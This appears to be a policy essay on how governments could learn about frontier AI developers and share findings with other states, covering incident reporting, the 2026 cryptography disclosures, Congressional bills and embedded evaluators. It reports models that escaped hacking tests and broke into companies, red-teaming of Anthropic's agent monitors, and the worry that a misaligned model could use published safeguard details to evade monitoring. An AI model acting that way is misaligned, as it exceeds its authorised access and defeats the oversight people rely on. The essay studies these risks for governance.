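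The domestic reporting rule also has to cover the same events as the government's promise to other states. For example, California's definition of a critical safety incident would leave out most of the break-ins of 2026. If a model had entered computers in several countries, the home government would also need the developer's logs to work out whom to warn.

### Capability warnings

A state might also promise to warn other states when a model on its territory becomes able to do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software that hospitals around the world use. This is the promise a partly informed government can best keep, because one good test of one model is enough to justify a warning, and other states can act on that warning even if the government has never examined the country's other models.

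Other states should treat the absence of a warning like the declaration of "none" in the worked example. It will reassure them only if the government would probably have noticed a danger. To notice one, the government needs recent test results for every powerful model, including those that companies use only internally, from versions without safeguards. CAISI and AISI have had such results for some models, but usually only as a release approached.

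A government would find it hardest to warn other states that AI had begun to drive its own development. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces still more capable AI. It cautions that this could make progress too fast for anyone to measure what the models can do. A government would then need up-to-date information to give the warning, but its tests would be going out of date faster than before.

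At present, the government would have to rely on the companies' own figures to warn other states about how much faster AI research is going. In its letter to Andy Burnham, the institute cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). This suggests that OpenAI uses its agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

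### Limits on training

An agreement to train no model above a certain size requires the most knowledge, because the government has to vouch for everyone. It must know of every cluster of chips large enough for a forbidden run, have some idea of what each is used for, and be able to tell whether several smaller clusters are secretly being used to train one model. Barnett adds that a government's count could also fall short because smuggled chips leave no formal records and armed forces may refuse to let anyone count theirs.

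For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes AI development easier for governments to track. But tracking gets harder every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ next year and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ the year after.

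To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each government would have to watch more and smaller clusters. A government whose inspectors missed few runs in the first year could miss many by the third, even if its honesty and effort didn't change. In the terms of the worked example, $d$ falls while $h$ stays the same.

Some agreements might also require a company to delete a model it has already trained. The government could watch engineers erase the files and still not know whether somebody had kept a copy. Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that all copies were gone, even if they were. An honest government could promise to order the deletion and punish anyone it caught with a copy, but it could not promise that the model no longer existed.

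Washington could not responsibly sign such a limit today, because the duty to report large runs and clusters lapsed with Biden's order.

### Human control and the Manchester Compact

Burnham has proposed a broader kind of promise. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that states should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on this during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

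- People can get AI to do what they intend, notice when it fails to, and intervene.
- Developers share their knowledge of the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
- Outside experts are able to verify that companies keep those risks under control.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, malicious users cannot get hold of it, and the public trusts it.

No government knows enough to promise the first of these. In the same letter to Burnham, the institute's director and research director wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful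 systems. Because developers do not know whether their models will always do as they intend, they cannot tell their home governments, and those governments cannot tell other states.

A government could more safely promise that its companies will follow certain procedures. It might promise that a named person approves every large training run, that monitoring covers all internal use, or that staff can stop any model at any time. To keep such a promise, it would have to know which internal models exist, what each may do without a person's approval, and whether the off switch works when tested.

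A company's word would not be enough for the last of these. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took six days to find that its supposedly complete shutdown had missed one version of the models involved. A government that told other states during those six days that the shutdown was complete would have unintentionally misled them.

The second guardrail could reduce governments' ignorance, because it asks developers to be open about what they know. But Downing Street's summary does not specify whether a developer should inform only its home government or others as well, or whether a government that hears of a risk must pass it on. If developers told only their home governments and those governments had no duty to tell others, foreign governments might learn nothing new even if every signatory kept the promise. The third guardrail raises a similar question about who would receive the experts'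 findings.

Britain itself would find the compact hard to keep, because no law lets its officials inspect the researchers and records that a leading developer has in London. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards define control by things companies can record and officials can inspect, such as who approved a training run and when staff last tested a shutdown, governments will at least be able to find out whether they are complying with the compact.

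## Would a better-informed government tell other states more, or less?

A government that learned more about its AI developers might tell other states less. Companies publish a good deal about their models and talk to foreign officials, whereas a government can classify what it learns and ask the companies to keep quiet as well. Other states might then be no better informed, because the government would be withholding information it previously didn't have.

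### How findings become secret

American classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company can normally publish what it discovers in its own laboratory. The rules can cover officials' own test results, though. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and Executive Order 14409 made the hacking benchmark classified too. An American official could therefore know how a model scored but be forbidden to tell another government.

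Intelligence agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ told the NSA but did not disclose it publicly until 1997, although American academics had published the same idea in 1976.

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often withhold evidence of other countries' violations because sharing it would reveal how they obtained it. This reason for secrecy is weaker when a government learns something from an AI company such as OpenAI, because it has no spy to protect. But the finding itself may be dangerous to share, as a method for breaking encryption would be.

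Secrecy would have to be severe to cancel out a large gain in knowledge. In the example of the forbidden training run, other states hear of a run with probability $dh$, the product of detection and candour. If $d_0$ and $h_0$ are the values before a reform and $d_1$ and $h_1$ the values after it, other states gain when

$$d_1h_1 > d_0h_0$$

Suppose an honest government detects one run in five and tells other states about every run it detects. If new powers let it detect nine in ten, other states would learn of more runs than before unless it hid more than 78 per cent of those it found. If it had detected half of all runs to begin with, hiding more than 44 per cent would leave other states knowing of fewer. The risk that a government will classify what it learns is therefore a weaker objection to better reporting where governments now know very little.

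### The cryptography findings of 2026

The clearest test of the objection came at the end of 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the administration and the companies had been discussing this privately since the summer.

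Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", though they are not publishing exact dates. In this case, the American government learned about a dangerous ability before the models reached the public.

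The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request when the report appeared. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

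The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office put out a joint statement. The agencies acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In a separate notice, the NSA called the same discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

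The two documents may be compatible. The NSA was addressing the operators of classified and military networks. Their secrets may have to stay safe for decades, and a foreign agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. But a foreign official reading both documents would have had to guess that this explained the difference.

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI added that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the affected algorithms' weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to their findings and will not publish their methods.

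### What Washington told its allies

The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so Britain may have known before the public did. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

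The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Nobody has disclosed whether British officials examined the mathematics themselves. If they had only the NSA's account to go on, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, though a third state might take it for that.

Other allies seem to have received much less information. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, Politico reported that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, asked whether Europeans would ever see the algorithms and expected the most important information to arrive late. The European Commission shared the American concerns, and German cybersecurity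 authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines for replacing old encryption (Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). Both were apparently responding to a warning they could not check.

Outsiders worked some of it out anyway, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be an attack that works on ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, a common kind of encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, had been "broken", though cryptographers use that word for any attack that is faster than it should be. Foreign intelligence agencies can read the same guidance, so the secrecy may have hidden less from them than from the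 public.

### How far the case supports the objection

The objection is right that the US government knew about the findings for months and, so far as is known, shared details only with its closest partners. But if the companies had told the government nothing, it could not have warned Britain privately or anyone else publicly. Other states did learn what they most needed to know for defence, which was that some current encryption has a new weakness and that replacements are available.

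It is harder to know what the companies would have told the world without the government's involvement. The joint statement describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which suggests officials influenced the timing. But VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. And a responsible company would probably have withheld the methods without being asked, since publishing them would help criminals.

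Cryptography is also unusual because part of the NSA's job is to break foreign codes, so a weakness that endangers American systems may be useful to the agency. Soghoian argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The American government has much less to gain from hiding something like a model's unauthorised visa applications. It might still hide a large training run from a rival to avoid revealing how far ahead or behind its companies are.

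The case suggests that American secrecy extends beyond encryption. According to VandeHei, the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than is publicly known, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them in what resembles a "secret regulatory regime". *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes the confidential testing framework, which is consistent with this account. If VandeHei is right, Washington knows more about some models than the public record shows, and secrecy explains more of its silence. But VandeHei's report gives little detail, and a government that examines models for hacking ability may still not know about training runs or how companies use AI internally.

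### Reports that bypass the home government

Companies can also inform other states directly. If OpenAI tells Japan how it protects its models, what Japan learns is not limited by what the US government knows. The most developed international arrangement for this is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow the code.

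Any organisation that develops advanced AI can take part. Twenty submitted reports in the first round, in spring 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese telecoms companies and other firms that are not frontier AI developers. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part in that round.

The questionnaire has seven parts. The first two cover how organisations identify and evaluate risks, and how they manage those risks and secure their systems. The next three cover what organisations publish about their models, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, and how they label AI-generated content. The last two cover safety research and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers online so that anyone can compare them, and asks organisations to update them regularly.

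The OECD does not audit the answers and has no inspectors to compare them with company records or test the models. Companies still have some reason to be accurate, because customers, journalists and former employees can read the answers, and consumer protection law in many countries punishes deceptive claims.

Such reports can replace part of what a government would otherwise have to collect and pass on. For example, a state with no frontier developer can read them, instead of asking Washington, to learn whether a company lets outsiders test its models. Because every company answers the same questions, the state can also see where one company's practices are weaker than another's.

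But the questions are mainly about procedures. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could have described its incident handling fully and sincerely without mentioning that one of its models had broken into a company in January, because it did not know about the break-in. The framework also does not require developers to list their internal models or announce training runs.

A company also cannot commit a state. If Anthropic assured Britain that it was training no model above an agreed size, xAI could still train a larger one, and if the assurance was false, the United States would not have broken any promise. A declaration about a whole country has to come from someone who can speak for every developer there and has the power to stop them.

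The home government can also stop foreign states from getting information directly from companies, as the White House reportedly did for a time in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay British testing. In the cryptography case, the companies agreed with the government on what they would disclose. Foreign states can therefore rely on companies' reports mostly for information the home government does not mind them having.

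### Reasons for a government not to ask

A government may also prefer not to know, which social scientists call strategic ignorance. The sociologist Linsey McGoey describes in *The Unknowers* (2019) how officials and companies use their own ignorance to avoid blame when something goes wrong.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) demonstrated the temptation in a small experiment. Participants could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, they could not see the other person's payment but could reveal it for free by clicking a button, and nearly half did not click. Among participants whose hidden payments matched the first version, fewer than 40 per cent chose the equal split.

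International law can give governments an incentive not to know. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. The court said states have a duty not to "knowingly" let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. If a duty depends on knowledge, a government that does not know has a defence.

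Political duties can have the same effect. In May 1994, during the Rwandan genocide, a Pentagon discussion paper warned that an official finding of genocide could commit the United States to act. American officials already knew a great deal about the killings, but they avoided the finding for that reason.

A government that confirmed that its leading AI company had an uncontrollable model might have to shut the model down, warn rival states and explain itself to voters. That prospect would give it a good reason not to demand the test results, and it might prefer to hear that tests were continuing.

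The AI cases fit the theory only loosely. President Trump ended the duty to report large training runs, but his administration said this was because Biden's order burdened innovation, and it demanded incident reports in October 2026. Britain has declined to make companies report incidents but has spent heavily on testing their models. Chinese officials have an economic motive not to look for dangers, but this does not prove that they have avoided looking.

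No public evidence shows an official turning down information about a frontier model to avoid responsibility for it. Such evidence would be rare even if the practice were common, because an official with that motive would be unlikely to write it down. For now, expense, lobbying and a dislike of regulation explain the known cases at least as well.

The cryptography episode supports one premise of the theory, that knowledge creates pressure to act, although officials took the information despite that pressure. Once the NSA had the findings, it had to consider asking American companies to stop their research, and it eventually issued a warning that unsettled allies and markets.

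### When other states benefit

A government can choose to share what it knows, as the NSA did with Britain. It can also notice when it is about to break its own promises. If the United States agreed to limit training runs and learned that a company was planning one above the limit, it could intervene before the run began. Without that information, it would find out afterwards, perhaps from a rival.

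Knowledge also makes it easier to hold a government to its commitments, because one with inspectors inside every company cannot claim ignorance when a forbidden training run is discovered. The law can partly remove that excuse even for governments that avoid looking. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. If an AI agreement used the same standard, governments would gain less by staying uninformed.

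A better-informed government may still not tell other states what it knows. Soviet leaders knew on 26 April 1986 that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but they announced the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Moscow could not keep the accident secret because other countries had their own evidence. They are less likely to have such evidence of a dangerous AI model, which can stay inside a company without leaving a trace abroad.

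A government that learns more about its developers is therefore most likely to tell other states when it has promised in advance to share that kind of fact and has reason to think they would eventually find out anyway. It also helps if officials can share the useful part without the dangerous part, as they did when they warned about encryption without publishing the attack. Sharing is least likely when the agency that holds the information can use it against the states that want it. A government would usually find it easy to warn other states that a model has escaped its limits and entered their computers, because the victims need the warning and may find evidence of their own. Better access to developers would do little to make the details of an attack on encryption easier to share.

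## What would give governments better knowledge that they could also share?

A government would learn most about its developers from measures that often produce knowledge it can't easily share with other states. The facts that are easiest to share reveal less about what models can do. A good proposal would give officials new facts that they can check at a reasonable cost, and let them share the result with another state without revealing secrets.

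### Lists of what companies should disclose

Noam Kolt and colleagues set out the basic idea in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Developers have the most current information about the risks of their models, and Kolt and colleagues want them to report the safety-critical parts to governments, other companies and civil society. In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues turned this into a list of questions about the models that companies use internally:

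- **Capabilities:** How do internal models differ from public ones? How do they score on tests of AI research ability? What share of the company's own AI use do they account for?
- **Use:** Which tasks do the models do? Do they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the models, and have its staff tried to get a model to fool the monitors?
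- **Governance:** Who can use the models, which uses does the company forbid, and how does it respond to worrying behaviour?

California's summaries of internal risk don't have to include most of these facts. An official would know what to ask next after learning, for example, that a company's models worked for days without direction and that experts reviewed only a tenth of the changes the models made.

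Officials could check some of the answers. For example, a company's code records should show who approved each change. Answers about capabilities are harder to check because they depend on how hard the company tried to get its model to perform.

The list may also miss some models. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure. This includes public models that staff also use this way, so a company could not avoid reporting a model by releasing it. But a prototype that staff are only testing might not count. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was taking a hacking test at the time.

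Companies would report test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The extra work looks modest, since they already publish such scores when they release a model. But the strongest models may soon get nearly everything right on the suggested tests, and the scores would then no longer show which model was better.

For the most sensitive figures, the list draws on work by Chan and colleagues (2026) on measuring how far AI has automated AI research. They suggest that companies could report changes instead of absolute amounts. If the share of a company's computing power going to internal models rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the company could report only that the share had risen by half. That would show the trend without revealing how the company divides its computing power.

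Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published a framework in October 2026 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A legal requirement would cover companies that would never volunteer this information, though officials would still need some way to check what they received.

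A government could share many of the answers about governance. It might tell another state, without giving away any trade secret, that every developer on its territory forbids its models to alter their own weights. It would be more reluctant to share test scores, since a rival could use them to work out who was ahead.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

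The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original, which went to committee on 23 July. One of the Democrats, Lori Trahan, has since revised it without its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the federal government much of what it now lacks.

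The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. The theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does "loss of control", which the bill does not define. On an ordinary reading, that would include a model that leaves its test and breaks into a real company. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Anthropic had found three of its models' break-ins by 24 July, so it would have had to tell the Commerce Department by about 27 July, three days before it told the public.

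Every three months, large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use. A company would need the regulator's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

The largest companies would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the government. This duty applies to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The evaluator would see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including those for internal use. At least every six months it would send a report to the regulator and the company simultaneously, so the company would have no chance to sit on it. The evaluator would also have:

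- to describe any limits the company had placed on its access,
- seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held,
- 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

The regulator could read the full report and the evidence behind it, and order another assessment to test the findings. California's office has no comparable way to check the summaries it receives.

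The July text also handles sharing better than most proposals. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the company would have to publish a redacted copy and explain the redactions, and officials could challenge excessive ones. Foreign governments could read that copy without asking Washington. The full reports would be exempt from public records requests, and the reporting sections list federal officials and state attorneys general as recipients, but no foreign government.

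The bill still leaves gaps. Large developers would have to register each year, but they would report their owners, addresses and contacts, not their models or planned training runs. The regulator could raise the $10^{26}$-operation threshold that brings a model under the law but could not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, some models as capable as those covered today would fall below the threshold. The leading companies will probably keep training above it, so this gap matters most for smaller companies.

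Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but goes further by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. That requirement would still give a company little reason to disclose a model it does not plan to release. Schiff seems aware of this problem. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted the law to require them at every company.

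Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a secondhand account, describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. The evaluators would have to alert the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that found certain kinds of imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the government every report, including those that found smaller problems.

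None of these bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the first six-monthly report might take two years to reach the government. The July text would give Commerce 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator.

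### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the bill on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Officials would test models before companies deployed them internally and before they released them, which no American law now requires.

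Placing officials inside AI companies would narrow the knowledge gap where it is widest. The officials would see the tests for themselves and could ask the engineers about anything odd. They might still arrive late, because it is often unclear when a company has deployed a model.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models, or the resources that go into them, may grow, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce either rule, CAISI would need regular measurements of AI research inside each company, which it currently has no right to get.

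CAISI could not do this with its present staff of 30, because placing six evaluators at each of the five companies with testing agreements would take all of them. An earlier bill from June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a small website. That is about ten times what CAISI was due to get in 2026, but about a tenth of the cost of one of the largest training runs in 2025, so money is a weak reason to reject the idea. Recruiting enough evaluators will be harder than funding them, because they could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

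Resident inspectors can become too deferential to the companies they inspect. American bank examiners have long worked full time inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found this problem among its own examiners. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce the risk, though some knowledge of how a company works would be lost with each move.

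A government could vouch for its own evaluators' findings, and another state should value that more than a company's assurance. But the findings would be government information, so officials could classify them. Congress could make secrecy less automatic by requiring the evaluators to write, for each report, a short version that allies may read. It might record that officials had tested every internal model at a company before deployment, and how many had failed. It would omit the test questions, the models' answers and the models' names.

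The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the evaluators would arrive in the second half of 2028.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Some private evaluators already have access to developers' internal information and systems; METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic for some time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

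Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining them; and Goodfire, which tries to understand how they work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

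| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Can the company block a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Delays | No such term known | OpenAI can request them |
| Government's right to the findings | None known | None known |

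Governments can read whatever these organisations publish, but neither company is publicly known to have promised any government the unredacted findings. An evaluator that found something alarming might therefore know about it for weeks before any official did, especially if OpenAI asked for a delay.

The arrangement still has advantages for other states. It costs governments nothing, and a foreign government can read METR's reports without relying on Washington to pass them on. METR also has less reason than a government to make a national champion look good. Gathering files for METR can also help a company learn about itself, as Anthropic did when it found its January break-in.

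Such access lasts only as long as the companies want it to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. The White House task force is pressing for similar audits without a law. According to Hashim and colleagues, it has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear whether the auditors will report to the government or only to the companies that pay them.

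These evaluators would be far more useful to governments if their agreements let them report an urgent danger to CAISI or AISI immediately, regardless of the company's view on publication. This would be a small change, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require much the same of licensed evaluators.

### Employees who report problems

Employees can tell a government about things it would not think to ask about. For example, someone on the OpenAI team that noticed its models' message board in May 2026 could have explained it to an official weeks before the company's leaders understood it.

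Whether employees can safely talk to outsiders became a public question in October 2026. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

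The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these accounts, because it depends on exactly what the three passed on and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI is right that its rules were broken, its remaining staff could become more cautious about what they tell METR. Five weeks later, METR became one of the company's embedded assessors, and it will learn much more if employees know what they may discuss.

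The law may not protect such conversations. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators among those recipients. Legislators could add licensed or embedded evaluators at almost no cost.

Congress has considered wider protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists protection for whistleblowing employees among the provisions of the draft Great American AI Act. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report an incident to the regulator. But the regulator would be required to review only developers' reports, so it could leave an employee's unread.

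One employee's account may be mistaken or incomplete, so officials need the power to examine the company's records before they rely on it. Sharing the account with other states is even riskier, because it could expose the source. OpenAI's internal prototype had so few users that almost any detail about it might have identified the employee. It is safer to use the warning as a reason to demand the records, and then to tell other states only what the records show.

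### Records of chips and computing power

Chip makers know what they have sold, and cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies could keep records for regulators. The paper suggests that a cloud company could usually tell from information it already has, without looking at the customer's data, whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used.

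The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together they perform

$$50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations per second, and reach $10^{26}$ in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. An invoice would show the number of chips and days but not how efficiently the chips ran. At 20 per cent of top speed the same job would take 116 days, so an estimate from invoices alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to show that a company could have carried out a very large run.

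Such records would give a government evidence that does not come from the developer, at little cost, since sellers already keep invoices. They work best for developers that rent computing power from another company. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so its cloud records would come from the developer itself. Officials would need to inspect those data centres or look further up the supply chain.

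Barnett expects governments to find new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Governments may miss smuggled chips and chips at military sites. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters. If they do, governments could ask internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic between the clusters, though a skilled developer might be able to disguise it.

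Other states could check chip records more easily than any other facts about AI, for example by comparing them with chip makers' sales, but even perfect records would reveal nothing about how a model behaves. Barnett describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors would learn hardly anything about the models, but nobody could use the chips while they were off or disconnected.

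### Objections

Companies worry most about trade secrets, because a list of internal models and their uses could show competitors which methods work. Charnock and colleagues would limit the public version to a broad summary, give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence, and delay publication where timing is sensitive. They admit that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator disliked what it found, but argue that companies gain from discovering problems early. That is true of most problems, but a company facing lawsuits or a suspended model might reasonably disagree.

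A regulator that held every developer's secrets would also attract spies, and government staff can expose sensitive access themselves, as a US government staffer did in 2025 with dozens of xAI's models. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could read published details of its safeguards and use them to evade monitoring. The July text of the FRONTIER Act tries to limit leaks by restricting incident reports and risk summaries to staff who need them. It would also let companies require their annual compliance auditors to work on site and take no copies. If the evidence stays at the company, less can leak from Washington, but officials also have less to show an ally who doubts their conclusion.

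Other critics fear what a government would do with the knowledge. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The company had reason to want a limit, because it had lost two models in June after receiving a letter that did not specify the danger. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

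Governments can have the right to know without an unlimited right to intervene. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for emergency orders. It would make the commerce secretary give written reasons for a final order and say what would get it lifted, which is more explanation than Anthropic got in June. Limits of this kind might also make companies more candid, because they would know better what a report could lead to.

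The objection that rules are premature is stronger. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A law requiring such evaluations and audits now might produce confident reports with little evidence behind them, and a government that repeated those reports to other states would spread the error.

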